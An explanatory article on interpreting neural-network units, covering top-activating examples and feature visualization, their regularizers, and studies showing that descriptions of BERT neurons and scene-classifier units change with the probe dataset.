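# Top-activating examples and feature visualizations: dataset dependence, manipulability and causal checks

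## How are a unit's strongest inputs found, and what are they taken to show?

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through many layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous list. Training sets the weights in these computations, and nobody decides in advance what any one number will represent. To find out, researchers often start by looking for the inputs that make that number largest.

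The search for a unit's strongest inputs comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex while the cat viewed images, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys the methods that apply this approach to artificial networks, where the experimenter can measure every unit's activation exactly and usually knows all the connections.

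A *unit* is the component being described. It may be a single neuron, a channel (one set of weights that an image network applies at every position of the image), or a direction in a layer's activation space (a weighted combination of the layer's neurons). Its *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input. A *description* is a claim in words about what the unit responds to or does, such as "this detects curves". It is a hypothesis until someone tests it.

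Some units cannot be described briefly because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond strongly to several unrelated kinds of input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature is a direction in the layer, and researchers use these features as units because a feature is more likely than a neuron to match a single kind of input.

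### One formula, two places to search

Write f(x) for a unit's activation on the input x, and X for the set of inputs to search. The strongest input is

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x),$$

the x in X for which f(x) is largest. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named this activation maximization. They started from the obvious procedure, which is to run the training or test set through the network and keep the samples with the highest activation. Then they remarked that the restriction to a dataset was needless. The same maximization can run over every possible input of a fixed norm (roughly, a fixed overall intensity), whether or not anyone has ever photographed it.

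Top-activating examples and feature visualizations both show inputs that strongly activate a unit, and they differ only in the set of inputs searched. For top-activating examples, that set is a *probe dataset*, a finite collection of inputs that need not be the training data. The computer calculates the unit's activation on every input and keeps the few with the highest values, commonly nine for images. A typical example for text is a dashboard on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues sparse-autoencoder features. For one set of features from the language model GPT-2 Small, the dashboard uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens (word pieces) each, about three million tokens of web text. One of those features has the machine-written description "instances of the word 'curve' being mentioned". That description is based on the strongest activations within those three million tokens, and searching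 a different dataset can change a unit's top examples.

For a feature visualization, X is the whole input space, so there is no list of inputs to sort. CaffeNet, the classifier Nguyen and colleagues use for their illustrations, takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, so each input consists of about 155,000 numbers that can vary independently. X can also be something between a dataset and the whole input space. For example, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched only among the images that a separate image-generating network could produce.

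Searching the whole input space is harder with text, because a word can't be gradually changed into another to see whether the activation rises. Searching a dataset is therefore the standard approach for language models. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) point out in *ADAPT* that this is efficient for large surveys, since one pass over a corpus serves thousands of units, but inefficient for examining a handful of unusual directions. Their method builds short prompts with a tree search and then swaps tokens, using gradients to guess which swaps will help. It beat earlier prompt-optimization methods on sparse-autoencoder features from the model Gemma 2 2B.

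### How to make a feature visualization

For images, the best-known recipe is that of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*. It begins with an image of random noise. The network processes the image and the unit's activation comes out. Backpropagation, the same calculation that training uses to adjust weights, then gives the gradient of the activation with respect to the image: for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel changed slightly. The weights stay frozen and the image moves a small step in the direction of the gradient,

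$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where ε is the step size. Then the cycle repeats.

A channel has one activation at each position in the image, so f can be the activation at a single position or the average over all positions. Maximizing the activation at a single position gives an image with one instance of the pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used the average, which lets the pattern appear anywhere in the image.

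Running this loop with nothing added produces a very high activation, but the image is full of fine-grained static. Nguyen and colleagues show one such image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper, though no person would see anything in it. Only a tiny share of all possible arrays of pixels look like anything to a person, and nothing in the formula favours that share. The network's architecture also contributes. Many image networks contain convolutions that skip positions and pooling steps that merge neighbouring ones, and both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, which the loop then adds to the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand the phenomenon, but they connect it with adversarial examples, which are slightly altered photographs that a network labels absurdly, such as a school bus labelled as an ostrich.

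One of the two main remedies in Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's recipe is to describe the image in the Fourier domain, as a sum of waves from coarse to fine, instead of adjusting pixels directly. They scale these waves so that all frequencies have equal energy, which slows movement in the fine-grained directions, and they separate out the usual correlations between colours in a similar way. The maxima stay where they were, but the search takes a different route, which may affect which of many local maxima it reaches. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were not sure whether they had only sped up the search or also regularized it.

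The other remedy is to alter the image slightly at every step. The program pads it by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16, rescales it by up to 5 per cent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding away. A pattern that activates the unit only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid then loses its effect, while a curve or an eye still activates the unit. The picture is finished after 2,560 steps.

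Other researchers add an explicit penalty. They maximize f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for images with some unwanted property and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A usual choice for R is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Any such term, or any other method with the same effect, is called a regularizer, and it strongly affects the final picture. Penalizing total variation suppresses static, but it also suppresses sharp edges. If a unit responds to very fine texture, a smoothed picture will leave that texture out, and a viewer can't tell that it is missing. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, name this as one reason to doubt that the images faithfully show what activates a unit. A learned image generator makes the problem worse in one respect. Its pictures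 look the most like photographs, which makes it hard to know which parts came from the unit and which from the generator.

Much of the method's development has been in its regularizers. Erhan and colleagues used almost none, but they worked with tiny images (28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the method to convolutional networks that classify photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) combined several new regularizers because earlier pictures had been hard to recognize, and in the same year Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google introduced jitter. The 2017 recipe combined jitter with the Fourier description. The approach is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to sparse-autoencoder features,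 with penalties and random transformations, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a newer variant that fixes the strength of each wave and optimizes only its phase.

### The case for synthetic images

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue for optimizing images, rather than only looking at real ones, because optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Features appear together in photographs, so if a unit's top examples all show a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch, and more photographs like these will not show which. Their own examples come from a single layer of InceptionV1. For one unit, the dataset examples suggest baseballs, while the optimized image suggests stripes. For other units, the pairs are animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness,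 and buildings or sky.

An optimized image starts from noise, so it has no co-occurring features to begin with. Olah and colleagues say in *Zoom In* that everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more, and they take this to establish a causal link. Cardoso and colleagues make the same case for text. When a topic and a language occur together in a corpus, searching that corpus will not show which of the two a unit responds to.

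The argument seems right, but it is strongest for images that nobody can interpret. The static in an unregularized image causes the unit to fire just as the stripes do. A regularizer removes some of these causes because people cannot interpret them, which brings back assumptions about what images normally look like. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert make a similar point by placing all the methods on a spectrum. Unregularized images, at one end, avoid misleading correlations but have little connection to how the network behaves in real use. Dataset examples, at the other end, are realistic but confounded. A readable feature visualization falls in between and has some of both problems. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) and later work by Zimmermann and colleagues tested experimentally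 whether people can identify the cause from the picture.

The 2017 article also used real images as evidence alongside optimized ones, as one of its cases shows. A single optimized image for a unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then added a diversity term, which favours a set of images that differ from one another but all activate the unit. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one curved upwards, so fur texture seemed a better guess. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled a dog's coat.

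### Three things a description may claim

If a unit's top-activating examples and feature visualization all show curves, someone might call it a curve detector, which could mean three things. The first is that curves activate the unit most strongly. The second is that its activation tracks curves over its whole range, so that a middling value indicates a flat or broken curve and zero indicates no curve. The third is that the network uses the unit to process curves, in which case silencing it should change the output for images in which curves matter.

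A unit's strongest inputs are direct evidence only of what activates it most. Knowing x* tells us that f(x) is no higher anywhere else in X, but not how f behaves below that maximum. Borowski and colleagues note that an input which produces, say, 70 per cent of the maximum activation may contain something quite different, which can't be seen in the picture of the maximum.

The maximum can even be unlike everything the unit normally responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) retells an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár about a unit that responds to Gaussian noise, the static of an untuned television. If the unit's activation measures how probable an image is under a Gaussian distribution, it is highest for the distribution's mean, a plain grey square, but in a space with thousands of dimensions practically no sample lies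 near the mean. A search over all images would therefore return the grey square rather than the static that a search over a dataset of noise would return.

Erhan and colleagues had been more hopeful. Starting from nine random images, they usually arrived at roughly the same pattern, and they concluded that a unit's response has one dominant peak and that showing it gives "a good characterization of what the unit does". They were inferring the unit's general behaviour from its strongest input, and the evidence for that inference is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues report that different random starts often converge on similar images even though a unit may respond to several distinct kinds of input, as with a CaffeNet face unit that responds to both human and lion faces. The runs may therefore agree more because of how the search works than because of the unit itself.

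In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a family of neurons in InceptionV1 and asked whether the images that maximize a neuron represent its behaviour. They concluded that there is no substitute for looking at a neuron's responses to real images at every level of activation. So for one neuron, Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing their activations.

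Top-activating examples and feature visualizations don't show what a unit contributes to the output, because that depends on what happens after f. Setting every weight that leads out of a unit to zero removes its contribution but leaves its top-activating examples and feature visualization unchanged, so evidence about contribution has to come from elsewhere. The case for curve detectors in *Zoom In* includes a separate argument based on the later neurons that take them as input, such as those for circles and spirals. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, first describes features of an aircraft classifier by their top-activating image patches and then suppresses some of them to see whether the classifier's scores change. Google Research's 2018 post *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which announced the follow-up to *Feature Visualization*,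 concedes that the previous year's work "was missing something important", namely how these neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

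## Why did the same BERT neurons seem to mean different things on different datasets?

Changing the dataset used to probe a neuron can completely change the neuron's description, even though the network stays the same. The best-known demonstration is in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran several text datasets through BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, and read the ten sentences from each dataset that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer. The top sentences from Quora questions involved song titles, those from Wikipedia described events with dates, and those from novels shared a third pattern.

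Someone who had searched only Quora would have confidently given the neuron a short description and could not have told from the ten sentences that it was wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which the neuron seems to encode one simple concept but encodes something much more complicated.

### Ten sentences at a time

Google trained BERT to guess hidden words in a text and to judge whether one passage follows another. Every input begins with a special classification token, and at that position the final layer of the base-size model produces a vector of 768 numbers. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) intended this vector to represent the whole input in classification tasks. Bolukbasi and colleagues used it as the sentence's *embedding*, the point that represents the sentence in 768-dimensional space, and they call each of the 768 coordinates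 a neuron.

The search for top sentences works for any direction in this space, and a neuron is just a special case. Write h(s) for the embedding of a sentence s, and v for a direction of length 1. The activation is

$$f_v(s) = \langle h(s), v \rangle,$$

which measures how far the embedding extends along v. If v points along coordinate 221, this is the value of neuron 221. If v points in a random direction, it is a weighted sum of all 768 neurons, with weights that nobody chose for any reason.

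The 624,712 sentences came from four corpora: Quora Question Pairs, QNLI (a benchmark that pairs questions with text that may answer them), Wikipedia, and the Toronto BookCorpus, a collection of novels. For each direction and each corpus, Bolukbasi and colleagues kept the ten sentences with the highest activation. The corpora averaged about 156,000 sentences each, so a description based on the top ten uses fewer than one sentence in 15,000.

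Two annotators then read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, meaning any property the sentences shared, such as a topic, a turn of phrase or their length. Some sets held the top sentences for a neuron, some held the top sentences for a random direction, and others held sentences picked at random, to check how readily people see patterns. The annotators did not know whether a set was top-activating or random. They found a pattern in 80 per cent of the 25 neuron sets, 82 per cent of the 33 random-direction sets and 14 per cent of the 29 sets of random sentences. Across the four corpora, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average, whereas a neuron with a single meaning would have had one.

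The gap between 80 and 14 per cent is too large for the resemblance to be imagined. A neuron's top-activating sentences really are similar to one another, and the mistake is to generalise from ten of them to the neuron as a whole.

Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, summarizes the finding as the same neurons encoding different information depending on the dataset. This is slightly imprecise, because a neuron computes the same function on every dataset. Changing the dataset only changes which small part of that function we see.

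Neuron 221 shows different patterns in Wikipedia passages and in novels, even though BERT learned from both kinds of writing, so unfamiliar text cannot be the only cause of the disagreement. Devlin and colleagues trained the model on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and the BooksCorpus (800 million words), and two of the four probe corpora come from these sources. A researcher who searched only the training data would therefore still have to decide which part of it to search.

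### Random directions look just as meaningful

The 82 per cent figure for random directions is probably the most important number in the study, because it affects what researchers can infer from a pattern. Researchers who label a neuron "song titles" usually take a neat label as evidence that training gave the neuron a specific role. If they are right, neat labels should be more common among neurons than among random directions.

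A pattern turns up in 80 per cent of neuron sets, 82 per cent of random-direction sets and 14 per cent of random-sentence sets. The ratio of the first two rates is about 1, so finding a pattern essentially doesn't help distinguish a neuron from an arbitrary direction. Compared with random sentences, the ratio is nearly 6. A pattern is therefore decent evidence that similar sentences lie near each other in BERT's embedding space, but hardly any evidence about neuron 221.

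The samples are small, though. In their survey of how networks store features, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that Bolukbasi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A rough calculation that treats the sets as independent gives the difference between neurons and random directions a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Neurons might therefore yield patterns noticeably more often than random directions do without this experiment detecting it. A margin of that size doesn't affect the conclusion about random sentences, where the gap is 66 points.

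Even if the two rates are truly equal, the result has two possible explanations. Neurons and random directions may both lack meaning, and the top ten may look coherent for some other reason. Or meaning may be spread throughout the space, so that a random direction picks up some of it too. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had leaned towards the second explanation after a similar experiment on image networks. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, the images that most activated a single unit shared properties such as a rounded lower stroke, and so did the images that most activated a random combination of units. The same was true of photographs in AlexNet, an image classifier. They concluded that the space as a whole, rather than the individual units, holds the semantic information.

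A later experiment on AlexNet found the opposite. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and measured how much these overlapped with each labelled concept. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the combined area. They then rotated the layer's coordinates at random, which turns each unit into a random mixture of the original units but loses no information, since a later layer could undo the rotation. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent.

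The two image experiments used different tests, so their results may not contradict each other. Szegedy and colleagues looked at a handful of top images and judged whether they belonged together. Bau and colleagues tested whether a unit picks out a labelled concept across a whole dataset, penalizing it both for missing the concept and for responding elsewhere. A random direction could easily pass the first test and fail the second. The BERT annotators applied something close to the first test, which suggests that neurons did no better than random directions partly because the test was easy.

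The choice of layer is probably another part of the explanation. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes places in a network where the individual coordinates are special from places where they are not. In a transformer such as BERT, a running vector passes from layer to layer, and Bolukbasi and colleagues studied its coordinates at the final layer. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it through matrix multiplications, so one could in principle rotate the vector, adjust the matrices to match, and have exactly the same model with entirely different coordinates. Song titles, or any other feature, therefore have no reason to line up with coordinate 221 rather than with a mixture of coordinates. Features have some reason to line up with single hidden neurons within a layer, because a nonlinear function acts on each of those neurons separately, as it does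 on AlexNet's units.

This argument predicts the BERT result rather well, but it does not hold exactly in practice. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that a few dozen of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter language model took extreme values, which should not happen if the coordinates are arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to the optimizer, which rescales each weight's updates separately. Their finding means that "no more special than a random direction" is an approximation. It does not show that single coordinates are good units of description, because an extreme value need not mean anything to a human reader.

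### Where the patterns come from

If neuron 221 has no simple meaning, something else must make its top-activating sentences look alike within a corpus and different between corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes and test each.

The corpora lie in different parts of the embedding space. Bolukbasi and colleagues plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and the sentences clustered by corpus. They also trained a linear support vector machine, which can only divide the space with flat boundaries, and it classified sentences by corpus with high accuracy. This is firmer evidence than the plot, because UMAP can exaggerate gaps between clusters.

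Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, had already found a similar separation without using labels. They took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources (film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals) and grouped BERT's embeddings of them into five clusters. When they named each cluster after its most common source, 87.7 per cent of the sentences were in a cluster named after their own source. A standard topic model, which works from word counts, scored 24 per cent. Many of the errors are understandable, such as the subtitle "I am Spa'am, high priest of the boars", which was grouped with the Koran. The figure doesn't carry over directly, because their sources differ more than most corpora do and they averaged over all the tokens in a sentence instead of using the classification token.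 Still, the result makes it unlikely that the separation is a quirk of one choice of corpora or one way of embedding a sentence.

The descriptions disagree because each corpus is also a narrow slice of possible English, as Bolukbasi and colleagues put it, and different kinds of sentences activate the neuron most in each. A collection of Quora questions, for example, has few passages about medieval battles, so searching it won't show how the neuron would respond to one. Separation alone doesn't make the descriptions disagree, because two corpora could lie far apart and still vary in the same way along neuron 221, with song titles at the top of both.

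Local clustering explains why there is a pattern at all. If two sentences have nearby embeddings, their activations are close as well, and this holds for every direction v of length 1:

$$|f_v(s) - f_v(t)| = |\langle h(s) - h(t), v \rangle| \le \lVert h(s) - h(t) \rVert.$$

The difference in activation can't exceed the distance between the two points. BERT tends to place similar sentences near one another, so if one question about a song is among the top-activating examples, its neighbours are likely to be there too. The inequality holds whether or not v is a neuron, so the same thing happens along random directions.

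To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a locality score, which measures how much the sentences in a set are neighbours in the embedding space. The score was 0.026, versus 0.010 for the comparison sets, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004). But the score doesn't measure what share of the patterns clustering accounts for, which could be most of them or only some.

Finally, some of the effect may come from annotator error. People are good at finding something in common among ten sentences, and the 14 per cent for random sentences is a rough estimate of how often they do so when there is nothing to find. If annotators invent patterns at this rate everywhere, they invented roughly one in six of the patterns they reported for neurons, which leaves most of the effect in place. The 2.5 patterns per neuron may be more sensitive to judgement than the percentages are,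 because somebody had to decide when two patterns were the same. An annotator who writes "song titles" for one corpus and "names of works" for another might be describing the same pattern twice.

### A worked example with two corpora

The first two causes are easier to see in two dimensions than in 768. Suppose the unit's activation is the first coordinate, and the second coordinate happens to separate the corpora, with the questions in corpus A at +1 and the encyclopedia sentences in corpus B at −1.

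| Corpus | Kind of sentence | First coordinate (the unit's activation) | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | question about a song | 0.90 | +1 |
| A | question about a song | 0.85 | +1 |
| A | question about cooking | 0.40 | +1 |
| B | dated battle | 0.88 | −1 |
| B | dated election | 0.84 | −1 |
| B | description of a river | 0.35 | −1 |

A researcher with corpus A takes the top two sentences and writes down "questions about songs", while a colleague with corpus B writes down "dated events". Both have followed the procedure correctly and have accurate lists. If they pool the corpora and sort again, the order is song (0.90), battle (0.88), song (0.85), election (0.84), and neither description fits both of the top two sentences.

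The pooled list shows that both descriptions were wrong, but not what the right one is. The unit may be polysemantic, responding to two unrelated things, songs and dated events. Or it may respond to something they share, perhaps the mention of a particular named thing. Neither researcher would have had reason to notice it, because one saw only sentences about songs and the other saw only sentences with dates. A third corpus might add a third kind of sentence and rule out both explanations.

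Pooling works here because the two corpora reach nearly the same activation. Suppose the dated events had activations of 0.78 and 0.74, and corpus A had ten song questions above 0.80. The pooled top ten would then contain only songs, and the merged dataset would appear to strongly support a description that fails on half of it. A large corpus can also displace a small one from the pooled list because it has more sentences, and so more with extreme activations. It is safer to keep a separate top-ten list for each corpus alongside the pooled list, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' design allows.

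The example also reproduces the result for random directions. The direction v = (0.6, 0.8) mixes the two axes and leans towards the second. The song questions score 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.8 = 1.34 and 1.31, and the cooking question scores 1.04. In corpus B the battle scores 0.6 × 0.88 − 0.8 = −0.27, the election −0.30 and the river −0.59. The order within each corpus is the same as before, so this arbitrary direction gets the same two descriptions as the unit did. When the corpora are pooled, the three questions from corpus A score highest, and someone might describe the direction as a detector of questions. Real embeddings vary within a corpus along hundreds of directions, so two random directions won't usually give identical lists. But a description can still fit the top examples without being specific to the direction that produced them.

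### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

To keep apart the different things a pattern can show, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept.

A *global* concept follows a direction throughout the space, so sentences further along the direction have more of the property, whichever dataset they come from. This is normally what people mean when they say that a neuron encodes something. A *dataset-level* concept follows a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. In the worked example, "questions about songs" is at best a dataset-level concept, because it follows the first axis in corpus A but not in corpus B. A *local* concept belongs to a small cluster of neighbouring points. The sentences in the cluster are alike, but moving along the direction doesn't bring more of the property, and the cluster appears in the list only because it lies far along the direction.

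A top-ten list from a single corpus looks the same whether the concept is global, dataset-level or local. Researchers need a second dataset to tell a global concept from a dataset-level one, and they need sentences ranked below the top ten to tell either from a local one.

Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for global concepts with a test that uses the whole range of activations. They took a neuron and a word, grouped the sentences of a corpus by how strongly they activated the neuron, and counted how often the word occurred in each group. They called the pair monotonic if the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer from the lowest group to the highest. In each of the four corpora, between 23 and 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs were monotonic, but only 1.9 per cent were monotonic in all four.

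Of the pairs that are monotonic in one particular corpus, only about 6 to 8 per cent are monotonic in every corpus. A researcher who sees a word become more frequent as a neuron's activation rises in one corpus should therefore expect the trend to fail in at least one other corpus.

The remaining 1.9 per cent is too high to be noise. The study gives a similar chance rate, 1.7 per cent, but for only one corpus. That rate matches a division into five groups: five different frequencies can occur in 5! = 120 orders, two of which are monotonic (one rising and one falling), and 2/120 is 1.7 per cent. The probability that a pair would be monotonic in all four corpora by chance is (1/60)⁴, or about one in 13 million.

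Monotonic pairs are common in each corpus, so pure chance is a weak baseline. A fairer one assumes that each corpus has real trends of its own, unrelated to those in the others. The expected share is then 0.23⁴ to 0.30⁴, or 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, and the observed 1.9 per cent is more than twice the higher figure. Some of the excess may come from common words, whose frequencies are easier to measure and so more likely to show a clean trend in every corpus. Even so, BERT's final layer probably has some directions whose meaning holds across corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues also conclude that the model has such global concepts, which makes their result less bleak than its title suggests. But these concepts are rare enough that a neat list from one corpus is poor evidence of having found one.

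The test can only detect concepts that show up in the frequency of a single word. "Sentences about events with dates" might be a global concept and still fail, because dates are written with many different words. The 1.9 per cent is also a share of neuron-word pairs, and one neuron can appear in many pairs. For both reasons, it doesn't measure the share of neurons that have a global meaning.

### How far the result reaches

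All of these results come from the final layer of one model, BERT-base. That layer is an unusual place to look. During its original training, BERT used the vector at the classification token only to judge whether one passage follows another, and Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence until the model is trained further on a specific task. A coordinate of this vector therefore has less reason to correspond to a tidy concept than a unit elsewhere in the network might. Still, the annotators found patterns in four out of five top-activating sets, so the vector evidently groups similar sentences even without that extra training.

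The embeddings also represent whole sentences. A lot of later work on language models examines the activation at each token, where a description can be about one word and its surroundings, and where ten top examples often share the same word. Some of these units are probably more consistent in meaning across datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for neurons that promote one specific next token, because such a neuron should do the same thing in any context. Its prompts also came from a deliberately mixed dataset, and the top prompts for each unit it examined came from at least two parts of that dataset. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text, because the top prompts might then all come from one part.

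The study also has few annotated sets. The 25 for neurons are enough to show that the illusion is common in this layer, but too few to estimate its frequency to within a few percentage points. Evidence from other models and probe datasets is needed to say whether BERT's final layer is typical.

The survey by Shi and colleagues discusses what this means for research on polysemantic units, neurons that seem to mean several things. One popular explanation for them is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are part of what motivates this idea, but some of their apparent polysemanticity could come from the choice of corpus. To distinguish superposition from a corpus effect, researchers have to measure how the network represents its features, because lists of top-ten examples can't separate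 the two.

Shi and colleagues also point out that testing a description on a second corpus can refute it without showing whether the model uses the direction for anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues recorded the neurons' activations but did not change them, so their study does not answer that question.

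## Does the choice of dataset matter beyond BERT?

In the BERT experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues changed only the dataset they searched for top-activating sentences. Studies of other networks also report that results depend on the dataset, but many of them change the available labels or the units at the same time, so it helps to separate three kinds of dependence.

The BERT result shows *search dependence*, in which the same unit has different top-activating examples in different probe datasets. *Label dependence* occurs when a method chooses a unit's name from a fixed list, because the unit can only get a name on that list. *Training dependence* affects units that researchers create by training a second network, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on different text may learn different features.

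When search or label dependence gives one unit two different descriptions, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Both descriptions may be right in the case of training dependence, because they describe two different units.

### One scene classifier, two collections of photographs

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the same image network twice, once with 19,733 images from the dataset ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. The network is a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. People had marked the objects and object parts in both sets of images.

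One of the methods was Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues had used on AlexNet. It gives a neuron the label whose regions overlap most with the regions where the neuron is strongly active, if the overlap is more than 4% of their combined area. 123 neurons passed this threshold on both datasets, and about half of them got very different labels on the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues give the number as 60 in their main text and 69 in their appendix.

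| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (overlap) | Label from Pascal (overlap) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |

Polysemantic neurons could explain the disagreement: perhaps neuron 239 responds to pool tables and horses alike. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and rejected it, because only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But the overlap score also depends on how common a concept is, which makes the check weaker than it looks. Network Dissection always selects the most activated 0.5 per cent of the image area. If a concept covers a share p of that area, the overlap can't exceed

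$$\frac{\min(p,\ 0.005)}{\max(p,\ 0.005)}.$$

Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. If a dog filled a tenth of each image it appeared in, a perfect dog detector could score up to 0.42 on Pascal but no more than 0.10 on ADE20k. A mediocre detector could then easily pass on Pascal and fail on ADE20k. So a low score for the second label may only mean that its concept is rare in the images used to measure it.

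Explanations of whole predictions were as unstable across datasets as explanations of single neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts the network's output from the objects in an image. The most important objects for the prediction "hockey arena" included a grandstand and an ice rink when they used ADE20k, but were a plaything and a road when they used Pascal.

They also tried TCAV, which trains a linear classifier to separate images with a concept from images without it, then uses the classifier's direction to represent the concept. For 32 reasonably common concepts, the classifiers worked well on both datasets, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in this layer's 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity within about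 0.04 of zero, so the directions for "rock" or "bag" were nearly unrelated. This is a dependence on training data, because TCAV computes its directions from the labelled images.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining the network's last layer on the probe dataset to reproduce the original network's predictions. When they did this, the predictions agreed 75.7 per cent of the time with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal, so neither dataset closely matches the training data, and Pascal is the worse match. Images with the same label can also differ between datasets. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

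The experiment covers one network and one pair of datasets. ADE20k and Pascal differ in both their images and their labels, so the experiment does not separate search dependence from label dependence. The difference between "autobus" and "bus" is clearly one of vocabulary. The difference between "pool table" and "horse" probably reflects the images too, but checking this would require labeling both datasets with the same list of concepts.

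### A name from a fixed list

Any method in the line of Network Dissection has the same weakness. It labels a unit u by computing

$$\text{label}(u) = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; \text{overlap}_X(u, c),$$

where X is the set of probe images and C is the list of concepts. The answer depends on both. If the right concept is missing from C, the method still returns the best of the remaining ones, provided that it passes the threshold. The BERT annotators had no such list and could write down whatever they noticed, so label dependence can't explain their result.

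Newer methods replace hand-labelled images with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. This allows a longer list of concepts, but the methods can still only assign names from that list. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) makes this criticism and adds that such methods miss concepts too subtle for CLIP to represent. The researchers instead labelled about 6,600 autoencoder features by hand. One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lines up with the grid of patches into which the network divides the image. Others seemed to respond to vanishing points or to the narrow space between two objects. Labelling from a list of everyday objects would have left these features misnamed or unnamed.

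### Neurons that promote one word

Some neurons in language models may escape search dependence, at least in part. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez studied next-token neurons, which raise the probability of one particular next token. They found them by their output weights, giving each neuron i the score

$$s_i = \max_t \, \langle w_i^{\text{out}}, e^t \rangle,$$

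where w is the vector that the neuron adds to the model's running state when it fires, and e is the embedding of token t. In GPT-2 Large they kept the 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers.

This formula doesn't use a dataset. The description "promotes the word *number*" is a claim about weights, so it stays the same whichever corpus someone searches. But the contexts a search finds for the neuron firing can depend on the corpus. The top prompts for the "number" neuron include both "debuted at number one" and "passport number". A search of music journalism would probably find the first kind, and a search of official forms the second.

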